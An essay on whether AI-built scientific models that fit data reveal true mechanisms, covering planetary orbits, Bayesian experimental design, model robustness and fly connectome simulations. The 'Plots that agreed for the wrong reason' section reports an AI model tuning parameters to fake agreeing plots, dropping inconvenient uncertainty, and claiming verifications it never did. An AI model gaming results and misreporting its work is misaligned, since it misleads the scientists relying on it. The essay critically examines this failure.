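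A different kind of observation, the phases of Venus, separated the two. In Ptolemy's arrangement, Venus always stays between Earth and the Sun, so nobody should ever see it almost fully lit. Galileo saw it that way through his telescope in 1610. But this didn't settle whether Earth moves, because Tycho Brahe had proposed a third arrangement, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles Earth. Tycho's arrangement has the same relative positions of Earth, Sun and planets as Copernicus's, so it predicts the same phases. Evidence against it came in the 1720s, when James Bradley found that the directions of the stars shift slightly over the year, as they should if Earth is moving.

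Philosophers distinguish rival theories that agree on the data collected so far from rivals that would agree on all possible data. The second kind is controversial, and some philosophers doubt that it comes up much outside contrived examples. "Teaching AI to Build Scientific Models" needs only the first kind for its argument. An agent that stops searching when the fit is good has only the data it started with, and at that point the models of Ptolemy, Copernicus and Tycho may all remain candidates.

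### A network that predicts orbits

The same question has come up with neural networks. The Transmitter gives the example of a transformer that learned to predict the motion of simulated planets without learning the laws that determine it. Predicting an orbit requires less knowledge than one might expect.

For a circular orbit, with the Sun at the origin of the map and observations at equal intervals, this rule is exact:

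next position = k × current position − previous position

Here k is 2 cos α, and α is the angle the planet covers in one interval. If the planet moves 30 degrees per interval, k is 1.732. From the positions (1, 0) and (0.866, 0.5), the rule gives (0.5, 0.866), which is where a planet at 60 degrees should be. Three earlier positions are enough to work out k. The rule contains no masses or forces, yet it would predict the planet's position forever. The transformer presumably learned something much more complicated, but it did not need forces either.

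A single circular orbit also can't reveal the law of attraction. Suppose the Sun's pull weakens with the power p of the distance r. The time T for one orbit then follows from

T² = (4π² / K) × r^(p + 1)

where K is the strength of the pull. Whatever p is, some value of K makes Earth's year come out right. The laws differ only in what they imply for the other planets:

| How the pull weakens with distance | Earth's year (used to set K) | Mars's year | Jupiter's year |
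|---|---|---|---|
| As the distance (p = 1) | 1.00 | 1.52 | 5.2 |
| As the power 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.69 | 7.9 |
| As the square (Newton's law) | 1.00 | 1.88 | 11.9 |
| As the cube | 1.00 | 2.32 | 27.1 |

The real values are 1.88 and 11.9 Earth years. So the evidence for the square comes from comparing planets, and a predictor that calculates a new k for each orbit doesn't require that comparison.

Networks can find the law, however. Beisbart's *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites 2023 work by Lemos and colleagues that used machine learning to infer both the governing equations and the unknown masses of real physical systems from observations. Lemos and colleagues set out to find equations, whereas training a transformer to predict orbits rewards only correct predictions.

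### When prediction is enough

Perhaps none of this matters as long as the predictions are right. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that science aims at theories that agree with everything observable. On this view, a scientist can accept a theory without believing its claims about things nobody can observe.

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best modern case for this attitude. It has predicted structures for over 200 million proteins, and a large share of them appear very accurate when checked against data. Beisbart thinks this record makes it reasonable to expect the next prediction to be correct or very nearly so. A chemist who needs a protein's shape can use the prediction without knowing how the program reached it or how the protein folds into that shape.

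But a track record only supports predictions about similar cases. The rule for circular orbits could have a perfect record on planets and would still fail on the first comet, which spends most of its time far from the Sun and then swings around it at high speed. Van Fraassen's standard is also harder to meet than a fit to existing measurements, because it covers everything observable, including the results of experiments nobody has done yet. Even someone who cares only about prediction has a reason to ask which explanation is right, because the explanations give different predictions for the next kind of experiment.

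A network that predicts well may also contain something that scientists would like to know. According to the University of Cambridge, AI models trained on physics data sometimes predict better than the best theories, and nobody can see how. The Cambridge researcher Miles Cranmer wants to turn what these models have learned into theories that people can read, which would be pointless if only the predictions mattered.

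Guest and van Rooij (2026) go to the opposite extreme in *On Models, Prediction, and Scientific Roles Thereof*, arguing that psychologists should not expect computational models of the mind to provide numerical predictions at all. They argue that these models are meant to connect theory and data, and can't do so if they are confused with statistical models of the data. This is a fair warning against ranking explanations by their error scores. But a wrong number is one of the plainest signs that a model is wrong, so if we don't expect a model to predict numbers, we need another way to find out whether it is wrong.

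### How far simplicity helps

When several explanations fit the observations, scientists prefer the simplest, and the model evidence gives this preference a mathematical basis.

Astronomy seems to support them. In Ptolemy's Earth-centered system, the epicycles of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn all turn exactly once a year, in step with the Sun, but nothing in the system explains why. In the Sun-centered system the periods must match, because Earth's orbit produces all three epicycles. Suppose an Earth-centered astronomer would have considered ten periods equally likely for each planet. The chance that all three match the Sun's is then 1 in 1,000, while the Sun-centered model gives the match a probability of 1. The Bayes factor is therefore 1,000 in favor of the Sun-centered model.

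A defender of the Earth-centered system can make the match a rule. Tycho's system does this automatically, because its planets circle the Sun and move with it. Like Copernicus's system, it gives the match a probability of 1, so the Bayes factor between the two is 1. The preference for simplicity eliminated the Earth-centered system that didn't require the match, but not Tycho's, which is also wrong.

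Preferring simple equations can also make the result harder to interpret. A penalty on length would favor v² sin(2θ)/g, the version of the ball equation that omits the flight time. And in biology it is often unclear why the true mechanism should be simple. There was no evolutionary pressure to keep the number of ion channels low, and the crab's neurons contain currents that partly cancel each other. Hodgkin and Huxley's fourth power turned out well, but they chose it to save work.

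Preferring simple models is a sensible way to decide what to test first. It narrows the choice most when the competing models have unnecessary adjustable parameters, and hardly at all when they are equally simple.

### Success on new kinds of data

A better reason to believe in a mechanism is that the model succeeds on data unlike those used to build it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's law of gravity and small irregularities in Uranus's motion to calculate where an unknown planet should be. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. A random guess along the zodiac would come that close about once in 180 tries, and nobody had adjusted Newton's law to fit Neptune.

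The argument is strong, but it supports less than the whole mechanism. Le Verrier later attributed a small drift in Mercury's orbit to another unknown planet, which nobody ever found. Einstein's theory of 1915 explained the drift without one. In that theory, no force pulls the planets toward the Sun, and they follow the straightest available paths through curved spacetime. Newton's formula is still an excellent approximation, so Neptune was good evidence for how the pull varies with distance, but much weaker evidence for what the pull is. Similarly, in nerve physiology, Huxley's mistaken carrier theory produced a realistic-looking pulse.

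Putnam's argument also covers only the theories that someone has thought of. In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford pointed out that scientists have repeatedly failed to imagine the theory that later replaced theirs, even when the existing data already supported it. A theory can therefore be better than every known rival and still be worse than one nobody has proposed. AI could help by proposing more rivals than people would, though ModelSMC mostly proposed variations on a single idea.

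The evidence for a mechanism is most convincing when unrelated kinds of data lead to the same number. In 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin collected about a dozen estimates of how many molecules a standard amount of a substance contains. They came from phenomena as different as the jiggling of particles in water, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay, and they roughly agreed. Any one estimate might have had another explanation, but it would be very strange for all of them to agree by accident. Most physicists who had doubted that atoms exist gave up their doubts around that time. Matching the observations can therefore help establish a mechanism, but in this case it took about a dozen different experiments.

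### Plots that agreed for the wrong reason

The competing explanations so far have at least been honest attempts, but an AI agent can also produce agreement by adjusting whatever prevents it. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026), the physicist who later built BootLoops, describes in detail how this happened in his work with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced several times.

The task came from the theory of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. When electrons collide with their antiparticles, debris sprays out, and physicists describe the shape of the spray with a number called the C-parameter. Schwartz wanted to repair the prediction at one point in the distribution of this number, where the standard approximations break down. He chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself, and he gave Claude only written instructions.

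After three days Claude had finished 65 of 102 planned tasks and written a 20-page draft whose plots matched what Schwartz expected. When he read the draft, he found that Claude had been changing parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors causing the mismatch. For a later plot, Claude was supposed to combine three sources of uncertainty, but it decided that one was too large and left it out, then altered the curve to make it smoother.

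Suppose a draft of the thrown-ball model leaves out the factor of 2 and gives the distance as v² sin θ cos θ / g. Every predicted distance is then half of what it should be. Raising the speed in the model from 13 to 18.4 meters per second doubles the predictions, so they match the measurements at every angle, but the formula and the speed are both wrong. More distance measurements would not reveal the error, but timing the flight would, because at 18.4 meters per second the ball would stay in the air 41 percent longer than it does.

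The physics paper had a more serious error at its start. The central formula, on which everything else depended, was wrong because Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz didn't notice the error at first. He took hours to confirm that this was the problem, and then had Claude fix it with one short instruction. The plot in the finished paper looks similar to the faked one, so a reader could not tell from the two plots that only the finished one is based on a correct calculation.

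Claude's statements about its own work were also unreliable. It said it had verified results when it hadn't, and it made up coefficients for documents that were supposed to check the formulas. Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check the calculations too. Agreement among all three models was a good sign, but in a few cases all three had missed the same terms. The bugs came to light through checks that are standard in the field, such as whether the formulas reduce to known results in simple limits. Claude didn't know which checks to run, but once Schwartz named one, Claude ran it in about five minutes.

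The comparison with scientific modeling has limits. Claude was matching the output of a simulation program, and its adjustments were closer to cheating than to finding a second theory that fit equally well. The work also ended well, producing a correct paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. Still, the episode shows what can go wrong in an automated loop that measures success only by how well the results match. Schwartz nearly missed the central error even though he could have solved the problem himself.

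### What Schwartz reports of later models

By October 2026, Schwartz was writing that the models know more, make fewer mistakes and have better ideas. Sina's *哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后，他总结出了一套可复现的AI科研框架* (2026), a Chinese report on his second guest post, gives the example of Claude Fable 5 reproducing the results of one of his old papers in about 20 minutes, when the original program had taken him weeks to write. Claude also pointed out an inefficient step and supplied a better algorithm that he hadn't known.

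He also changed the test so that an integral counts as solved only if its full formula is known and a short program can compute it to any desired precision on an ordinary laptop. Anyone can then compare the result with the original integral, digit by digit. According to the BootLoops website, this standard is there to stop an AI from cheating. Adjusting a few parameters can make two curves on a plot agree to two or three digits, but a wrong formula would match 30 digits by luck only about once in 10³⁰ tries. Such a match establishes the answer here because the question is whether two mathematical expressions are equal, but it doesn't show whether they describe anything in nature.

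Claude was still overconfident. When it claimed a major breakthrough in physics, Schwartz could tell at once whether it was real, and often it was nonsense, but in fields he didn't know, he couldn't argue and had to ask specialists.

One of the projects he took to them shows how a theory can fit the observations even when its mechanism is wrong. The neutral theory of biodiversity assumes that chance alone decides which species in a forest thrive and which die out. It can match the mix of common and rare species in a forest quite well, but so can theories in which species differ and compete. Claude solved an equation from 2005 that nobody had managed to apply to large real datasets, and used it on a closely studied forest in Panama. The mix of tree species there was changing 4.5 times as fast as the theory allows.

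James O'Dwyer, an expert on neutral theory, admired the method. The calculation had ruled out chance as the full explanation, but he expected most ecologists to shrug, since they already knew that. He suggested subtracting what chance does explain and studying the rest, where the effects of competition and natural selection show up.

In genetics, the work led to a positive claim about a mechanism. Using the Harvard biologist Michael Desai's idea of studying pairs of mutations, Claude analyzed 5.7 billion neighboring pairs in the genomes of 113 people from the Gambia. Gene conversion, in which a cell copies a short stretch of DNA from one chromosome onto its partner, could explain about 95 percent of the departures from the standard model of ancestry. This result only shows that gene conversion fits the data, but biologists know from other experiments that gene conversion happens, so the explanation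 has support that a term invented for these data would lack.

### Whether people can follow what AI produces

Interpreting a result also requires someone who understands it. *BootLoops* (2026) describes a toolkit for a language model under human supervision. People can use it without fully understanding the tools, which is convenient but makes supervision harder. Schwartz could operate the tools in ecology and genetics but couldn't judge the results, so he needed ecologists and geneticists.

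Another group in Tübingen has tried to make the output easier to understand. AlphaGalileo's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics*, a press release from the university, describes a language model that designs experiments with quantum particles. Earlier systems returned one finished design at a time. Mario Krenn, who led the study, says his group often needed days or weeks to understand one, if they managed at all. The new system writes a program in Python, a widely used and fairly readable programming language, and the program generates a family of designs.

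Suppose a physicist wants setups for four, six and eight particles. Three separate diagrams may look unrelated, but a program with a loop that adds the same two components for every extra pair of particles shows what they have in common. The program also produces a setup for ten particles, which the physicist can test. If it works, the pattern is probably more than an accident of the first three cases.

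By the university's account, this is an advance in readability, but the problem is easier than interpreting a model of a nerve cell. Quantum theory is already known, so physicists can calculate what a proposed setup will do. They only need the program to show the idea behind the setup. But when ModelSMC names a program variable after the M-type current, the name is a claim about the cell. The fit tests the numbers the variable produces, which would not change if the variable were renamed.

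A neural network has no names to read, so researchers use special methods to find out what it has learned. These methods can mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested a great many spots without correcting for their number. If a scan has 10,000 spots and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about ten will appear active by chance.

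Several popular methods for explaining neural networks can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random settings, which haven't learned anything. One precaution is to run the method on an untrained network as well and see whether the explanation looks just as good. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to go further and treat an explanation like a parameter estimated from data, stating its uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives. They also ask whether the data could identify a single explanation. So when a scientist replaces a poorly understood brain with a network that imitates it, the data may not identify a single network, or a single explanation of the network chosen.

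A false theory can also provide understanding. In the philosopher Henk de Regt's account, scientific understanding requires neither a true theory nor consciousness. The Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 225 Henk De Regt* discusses whether such an account could provide a common test of understanding for people and machines. By a standard like this, an astronomer who could reason skillfully with epicycles understood something about the sky. A readable program could likewise give biologists a good grasp of a model that is wrong about the cell.

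Some systems may have no explanation that is both accurate and short enough to grasp. The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026) suggests that neuroscientists may need a new concept of understanding, because many complex behaviors have resisted mechanistic explanation. That may be true for the most complex behaviors. But even with a looser concept of understanding, a model's fit to the observations would not be evidence for one mechanism over another, and a doctor who wants to change what a circuit does would still need to know which parts to act on.

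## Keeping several models and testing them by intervention

Macke, Gedon and Wahl propose keeping several rival mechanisms. In Darth Sahara's summary, an AI should produce a set of explanations that all fit the existing data, then work out what each one predicts if someone changes the system. A prediction that all the models share is better supported than one from a single model. Where the predictions differ, scientists need a new experiment, and the disagreement can help them choose it.

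Interventions help because passive observation often can't identify the cause. If neurons A and B always fire together, A may drive B, or a third neuron may drive both. More recordings of the same activity will look the same either way. But if B keeps firing after an experimenter silences A, then A was not driving B.

### One protein, two explanations

A cell contains a steady 100 units of some protein. In one model, which we can call slow turnover, the cell makes 10 units an hour and the protein decays at a rate of 0.1 per hour, or about 10 percent. In the fast turnover model, the cell makes 50 units an hour and the decay rate is 0.5. Both models have the form

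dP/dt = k − δP

where P is the amount of protein, k the production and δ the decay rate. The amount stops changing when P = k/δ, which is 100 in both models, so even a perfect measurement of the steady amount can't tell them apart.

If production doubles, both models predict that the amount will eventually reach 200, so someone who only wants that number doesn't need to know which model is right. Stopping production would distinguish the models, because the amount would then fall as 100 × exp(−δt). After two hours, the slow-turnover model predicts about 82 units and the fast-turnover model about 37.

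The timing of the measurement also matters. The predictions differ most after about four hours, at 67 and 14 units. After two days, both models predict less than one unit, so measuring then would be useless for telling them apart. Doubling production would also separate the models if the measurement were made after two hours, when they predict 118 and 163 units as both rise toward 200.

To combine the models into one forecast, statisticians weight each model's prediction by its probability:

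p(y | x) = Σ p(y | Mᵢ, x) × p(Mᵢ | x)

Here x is the data so far and y is the result of the new experiment. This is Bayesian model averaging. If the two models are equally probable, the average forecast two hours after production stops is 59 units, which neither model predicts. An agent that reported only the average would hide the models' disagreement, which is the reason to run the experiment.

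### Choosing the experiment

With more models and more possible experiments, the choice calls for a calculation. The usual measure is the expected information gain, which *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) traces to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) defines it for parameters, and it has the same form for models:

EIG(ξ) = H[p(M)] − E( H[p(M | y, ξ)] )

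The symbol ξ stands for the experiment and y for its result. H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty. In bits, it is 1 for two equally probable models and 0 when only one is left. Nobody knows the result in advance, so E averages over the results the models predict, weighted by their probabilities.

*Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models* (2026) derives an equivalent form, which doesn't require a new posterior for every possible result:

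EIG(ξ) = E[ log p(y | M, ξ) − log p(y | ξ) ]

The information gain compares how probable a result is under the model that produced it with its average probability across the set. If production stops and the measurement is accurate, a result near 82 is practically certain under slow turnover but has an average probability of one half. The ratio is 2, and its base-2 logarithm gives a gain of 1 bit. Doubling production leads to a final amount of 200 under both models, so the ratio is 1 and the gain is 0. If the laboratory test gives the wrong one of the two outcomes one time in ten, stopping production yields only 0.53 bits.

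Another model has a different structure. The protein suppresses its own production, so the cell makes 2,000/(100 + P) units an hour, and the decay rate is 0.1. At 100 units, production is 10 an hour, just as in slow turnover. Doubling production means replacing 2,000 with 4,000.

| Model | 2 hours after production stops | 2 hours after production doubles | 2 days after production doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
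| Slow turnover | 82 | 118 | 199 |
| Fast turnover | 37 | 163 | 200 |
| Slow turnover with feedback | 82 | 117 | 156 |

Three equally probable models amount to 1.58 bits of uncertainty. Each column separates one model from the other two, which gives 0.92 bits of information, assuming a difference of one unit is too small to detect. Doubling production and measuring after both two hours and two days identifies the right model every time. When the list included only slow and fast turnover, the two-day measurement gave no information about which was right.

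*Beyond Accuracy*, a benchmark from November 2026, gives language models a larger version of this problem, with 20 candidate mechanisms and up to five new experiments. After each experiment, the agent learns how well every candidate fits all the data so far. Its instructions are to prefer experiments that are informative about many mechanisms at once over those that separate only the top one or two, and to avoid extreme conditions such as depletion, where the differences disappear, as they do when our protein has run out. This advice makes sense mathematically, because five results that each halve the list can narrow 20 candidates to one, while five that each eliminate one candidate leave 15.

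The formula may also rank an experiment that measures a decay rate to another decimal place above one that reveals whether there is feedback, if it counts every unknown equally. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* discusses such nuisance parameters, which a model needs but the scientist isn't trying to learn about. A scientist who wants to know the mechanism should count only information about it.

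Vision researchers already design experiments around disagreements between models. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte explains that people and many neural networks read ordinary handwritten digits almost perfectly, so the digits can't show which network works most like the brain. Kriegeskorte and others therefore use AI to create images that one network classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, and then ask people what they see. In a 2020 study by Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Kriegeskorte, the network that best predicted people's answers had learned how images of each digit are generated. It did better than networks that had learned only to sort images into classes.

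### What agreement is worth

The other half of the proposal, trusting what all the models predict, has a long history in ecology. Levins wrote in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He pointed out that every model of a population simplifies, so a result may come from the biology or from the simplification. He therefore recommended treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all lead to the same result, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

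His example of a robust result is that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a wider range of conditions. He reached it from a model with two kinds of environment, another with a continuous range, and a third that included simple genetics. For contrast, he took the claim that species with a high growth rate have smaller average populations. It follows from a standard growth equation, but a small addition can reverse it. If outside predators remove a fixed fraction of the population per unit of time, p, the population settles at

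x = K(1 − p/r)

where K is the number the environment can support and r the growth rate. With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, raising r from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the population from 500 to 800.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that this looks like a way to confirm claims without observing anything. If at least one of the models is true, whatever they all imply must be true. But modelers usually know that every one of their models is false in some respect, or don't know whether any is true, so agreement among the models doesn't prove their shared conclusion. In the protein example, if the cell really has feedback, the slow-turnover and fast-turnover models both wrongly predict 200 units.

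Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that most models are partly true and partly false, and that the aim is to find out what follows from the true part. He divided each model into a core, C, which all the models share, and a variable part, V. If C leads to the result R with every plausible V, then R follows from C alone. In the protein example, C is constant production with decay in proportion to the amount, and V is the speed of turnover. Since P = k/δ, doubling k doubles P at any decay rate, so the prediction of 200 doesn't depend on the speed. Experiments must determine whether a real cell fits C. Levins likewise said that scientists use observation both to choose the core and to test what it predicts.

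Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, applied this defense to predators and their prey. In the simplest model, the average numbers are

prey = m / (ab)

predators = r / a

where r is the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, a how easily predators catch prey, and b how well they turn prey into offspring. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so it increases the prey. With a = b = 0.1, changing r from 1 to 0.8 and m from 0.5 to 0.7 takes the prey from 50 to 70 and the predators from 10 to 8.

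The simplest model also predicts that both populations will rise and fall forever. Limiting the prey's space removes that prediction but not the effect of the pesticide. If the environment can support at most 200 prey, the same pesticide still raises their number from 50 to 70 and lowers the number of predators from 7.5 to 5.2. The effect also remains if there is a limit to how much predators can eat. Weisberg concluded that if predators and prey control each other's numbers in this way, and nothing else interferes, a general pesticide helps the prey. A farmer would still need to find out whether the insects in a particular field meet those conditions.

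*The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris 2021) argues against the intuition that agreement among models would be too great a coincidence if the result were false. That reasoning works for bathroom scales. If several scales from different manufacturers all show that a person weighs 300 pounds, the person almost certainly does, because the weight causes each reading and unrelated faults are unlikely to produce the same number. But the world doesn't cause a model's conclusion in this way. The conclusion follows from the model's assumptions, whatever the world is like. By this argument, Perrin's estimates of the number of molecules supported one another in a way that several models of a protein don't.

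A reply to Harris, *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, concedes that agreeing models don't meet the independence condition earlier defenders relied on, and that agreement isn't enough to show that a result is true. It still argues that agreement has some benefit, which seems right, though the benefit is narrower than Levins's slogan suggests. Agreement shows which assumptions a prediction doesn't depend on, but not whether the assumptions the models share are correct. The models in the Tübingen proposal do at least fit the data, so their shared assumptions have passed some test before their predictions are compared.

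### One language model, many similar models

A calculation shows how much the shared assumptions matter. Suppose five advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time, their mistakes are unrelated, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If all five say yes, the probability that they are right is almost 99 percent. Now suppose five models share an assumption that has a 70 percent chance of being true, and their common prediction is right if the assumption is true and wrong if it is false. The probability that the prediction is right is then 70 percent, no matter how many models agree.

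Models written by a single language model are likely to resemble the second situation. In the Tübingen group's nerve cell task, nearly all the programs contained the same extra potassium current. If they all predicted the same effect for a drug that blocks this current, the number of programs would add very little evidence that the prediction was right.

Using several language models helps less than one might hope, because they have learned from much of the same literature. *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (2026) describes a test with seven of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each was asked to calibrate the same simulation, which followed a material grain by grain, three times. One of the 21 sessions didn't finish. The others took different routes but arrived at parameters that agreed. This is good evidence that the answer doesn't depend on which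 language model does the work, but not that the simulation is realistic, since all seven used the same one.

The computing budget is better used on models that differ in the assumption the prediction depends on. For the protein, one model with feedback is more useful than ten more with different decay rates, even if the feedback model looks less plausible at first.

### When the right model is missing

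The set may also omit the true model, and comparing its members won't necessarily reveal this. Suppose that slow and fast turnover are the only candidates, production stops, and the experimenter finds 65 units after two hours, with a typical error of 5. Slow turnover predicts 82 units and fast turnover predicts 37, which is much further off, so Bayes' rule gives slow turnover a probability above 99.99 percent. But if slow turnover were right, a measurement that far from 82 would occur less than once in a thousand tries. A decay rate of about 0.22 would explain the result, but it wasn't among the candidates. The model that wins the comparison therefore still has to be checked against the data on its own.

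Expected information gain has the same weakness, because it averages only over results that the listed models predict. When the candidates are slow and fast turnover, measuring the final amount after doubling has an expected gain of zero. A program that always picks the experiment with the highest expected gain would therefore never make this measurement, even though it would reveal the feedback.

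This is the most serious difficulty with the proposal as Darth Sahara describes it. Agreement among the models is supposed to make a prediction more trustworthy, and disagreement is supposed to direct the experiments. If scientists follow both rules strictly, they will never test predictions on which all the models agree, so a shared mistake can go undetected indefinitely. Scientists can address this fairly cheaply by setting aside part of the budget to test shared predictions, starting with those that people intend to act on.

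Sometimes the experiments still reveal that the right model is missing. In the 2020 study of digits, the right model of human vision was evidently not among the candidates. One network performed best, but none fully explained people's answers to the images designed to make the networks disagree.

### From simulated to real interventions

An agent can try interventions on its simulators before any laboratory experiment. MechSim, the system in *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026), runs several simulators of the same problem and draws each one's mechanism as a graph, with variables as points and their influences as connecting lines. It treats uncertain parameters as distributions and uses interventions to support, reject or refine explanations. This is an easy way to find where models disagree. But an intervention on a simulator only shows what that simulator implies, so choosing between simulators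 still requires evidence from the real system.

Real interventions are also messier than simulated ones. To stop a cell from making a protein, biologists often add cycloheximide, a drug that blocks the production of nearly all proteins. The blocked proteins may include short-lived enzymes that break down the protein being studied. If those enzymes run low, the protein lasts longer than it normally would, and researchers can mistake fast turnover for slow turnover. The models therefore have to include the drug's effects on the rest of the cell.

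In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) and four co-authors contrast biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, with mathematics, where a computer can check a proposed solution at almost no cost and often immediately. They acknowledge that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but consider the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, still often anecdotal. They suggest that scientists choose which experiments to pursue, while the AI keeps reviewing the hypotheses and records which hypothesis led to each result.

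The best experiment can depend on how long each one takes. Stopping production yields 0.92 bits of information in two hours, while doubling it and measuring twice yields 1.58 bits in two days. A laboratory in a hurry would stop production first. One time in three, the result would indicate fast turnover, and the work would be finished the same day.

Good evidence that such choices help long predates language models. In 2004 Ross King and colleagues described a robot that worked out what yeast genes do by growing mutants on different nutrients. It kept a list of hypotheses and chose each experiment by weighing its cost against how well it would distinguish between them. This cost about a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random, and the robot did about as well as people. But the task was narrow, since the biology was already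 understood and every experiment was of the same kind.

Language models have had mixed success at planning experiments in simulated worlds. The weaker of Mandve and Fernando's two models found many more hidden laws when a conventional program chose the measurements. Yu and colleagues' agents sometimes kept a hypothesis that their own results contradicted. Both findings favor having the language model propose mechanisms while a statistical program picks the experiments and updates the probabilities.

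Robin, a system that the nonprofit FutureHouse presented in 2025, looked for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of vision loss. It proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear debris. Robin suggested drugs, people tested them on cells in the laboratory, and Robin analyzed the results and suggested more. This led to ripasudil, an existing eye drug that made cultured cells clear more debris. Robin then proposed an experiment to find out why, which showed that the drug raises the activity of the gene ABCA1. This increase might cause the extra clearing or merely accompany it. Blocking ABCA1 and checking whether ripasudil still increases clearing would help separate the two explanations.

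## The fruit fly brain and the problem of scale

Biologists can manage an experiment that blocks one gene in cultured cells, but the fruit fly brain, the essay's closing example, has far too many parts to test one by one. Biologists have mapped the connections among its more than 100,000 neurons, and models of the activity in its visual system already exist. According to Darth Sahara, the Tübingen researchers think a single correct description gets harder to find as such systems become more complex.

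### What a connectome contains

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, biologists image the tissue in very thin layers with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from layer to layer, and people correct its mistakes.

The FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female fly's brain in October 2024. It covers 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, and for most neurons it includes the main neurotransmitter, the chemical a cell releases to signal to others. In September 2026, the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, Google and other partners published a map of a male's brain and nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) call it the largest brain map to date. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞*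 (2026) that the map has 166,700 neurons and took 44 person-years of manual corrections.

These maps leave out much of what a simulation needs. They show how many synapses join two neurons, but not how strongly each synapse acts or how quickly the receiving neuron responds. They also don't show the effects of neuromodulators, which can change how a whole circuit behaves without changing its wiring. In an interview with New Hampshire Public Radio (2024), Macke compared a connectome to a road map, which shows how someone could get from A to B but not which trips people take.

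### Filling in the missing numbers

Macke's group and Srinivas Turaga's laboratory at Janelia tried to work out the missing numbers for the motion-detecting part of the visual system. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes the result.

A fly's eye has roughly 700 to 900 facets, and nearly the same set of neurons repeats in a column behind each one. The group combined several partial maps into one standard pattern and repeated it 721 times. The resulting network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

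Most neurons this early in the visual system don't fire spikes, so the model can use a simpler equation than Hodgkin and Huxley's:

τ dV/dt = −V + V₀ + e + Σ α σ N f(Vⱼ)

V is a neuron's voltage, V₀ its resting voltage, and τ the time constant that sets how quickly the neuron responds. The term e is the light signal, which only the light-sensitive cells receive. The sum covers every neuron j that connects to this one. N is the number of synapses between the two, σ is +1 if they excite and −1 if they inhibit, and α is the strength of a single synapse. The function f is zero until the sending neuron's voltage passes a threshold, and then rises linearly with that voltage.

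The connectome supplied N, and data on the cells' neurotransmitters supplied most of the signs. That left τ, V₀ and α to be learned. Neurons of the same type share τ and V₀, and α is the same for all connections from one type to another. Ten synapses from an Mi1 cell to a T4 cell are therefore twice as strong as five between another Mi1 cell and T4 cell, but they may be weaker than five from a different type of cell.

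These assumptions greatly reduce the number of unknowns:

| What the model assumes | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|
| Any neuron can connect to any other | 2,196,421,955 |
| The same pattern repeats in every column | 3,046,355 |
| Connections reach no farther than five columns | 384,605 |
| Only cell types that connect in the connectome connect in the model | about 55,000 |
| Strength is proportional to the number of synapses | 734 |

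The largest reduction, by a factor of 721, comes from the eye's repeating pattern. The last two rows, which depend on the connectome, contribute another factor of about 500. Much of the central brain has no such pattern, so a model of it would have far more unknowns for each neuron.

To find the 734 numbers, Lappalainen and colleagues trained the network to detect motion, as the real circuit presumably does. They showed it scenes from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film for which the exact movement at every point in the image is known. A small additional network estimated that movement from the simulated neurons' activity. It received the activity from only one instant at a time and had no memory, so the simulated fly circuit had to detect the motion.

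The training used no recordings of neural activity. Turaga told New Hampshire Public Radio that the aim was to find the motion detector "that does it the way the fly does", not the best one in the world.

### How the models compared with real neurons

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models this way. All started from the same parameter values but ended up with different ones, so the group compared the models' predictions, mainly those of the ten best, with results from 26 published studies.

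Some visual neurons respond mainly when light gets brighter and others when it gets darker. Experimenters had established this preference for 32 cell types. The models' median prediction was correct for all 32, and the model that did best on the motion task was correct for 30. Guessing would get all 32 right about once in four billion tries. But models with the full wiring and random parameters also predicted these preferences accurately, so this result is mostly due to the wiring and the signs of the synapses.

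T4 neurons respond to moving bright edges and T5 neurons to moving dark ones, and each type has four subtypes that prefer different directions. The trained models reproduced this and correctly predicted that the neurons that provide input to T4 and T5 have no preferred direction. The models with random parameters did poorly on motion.

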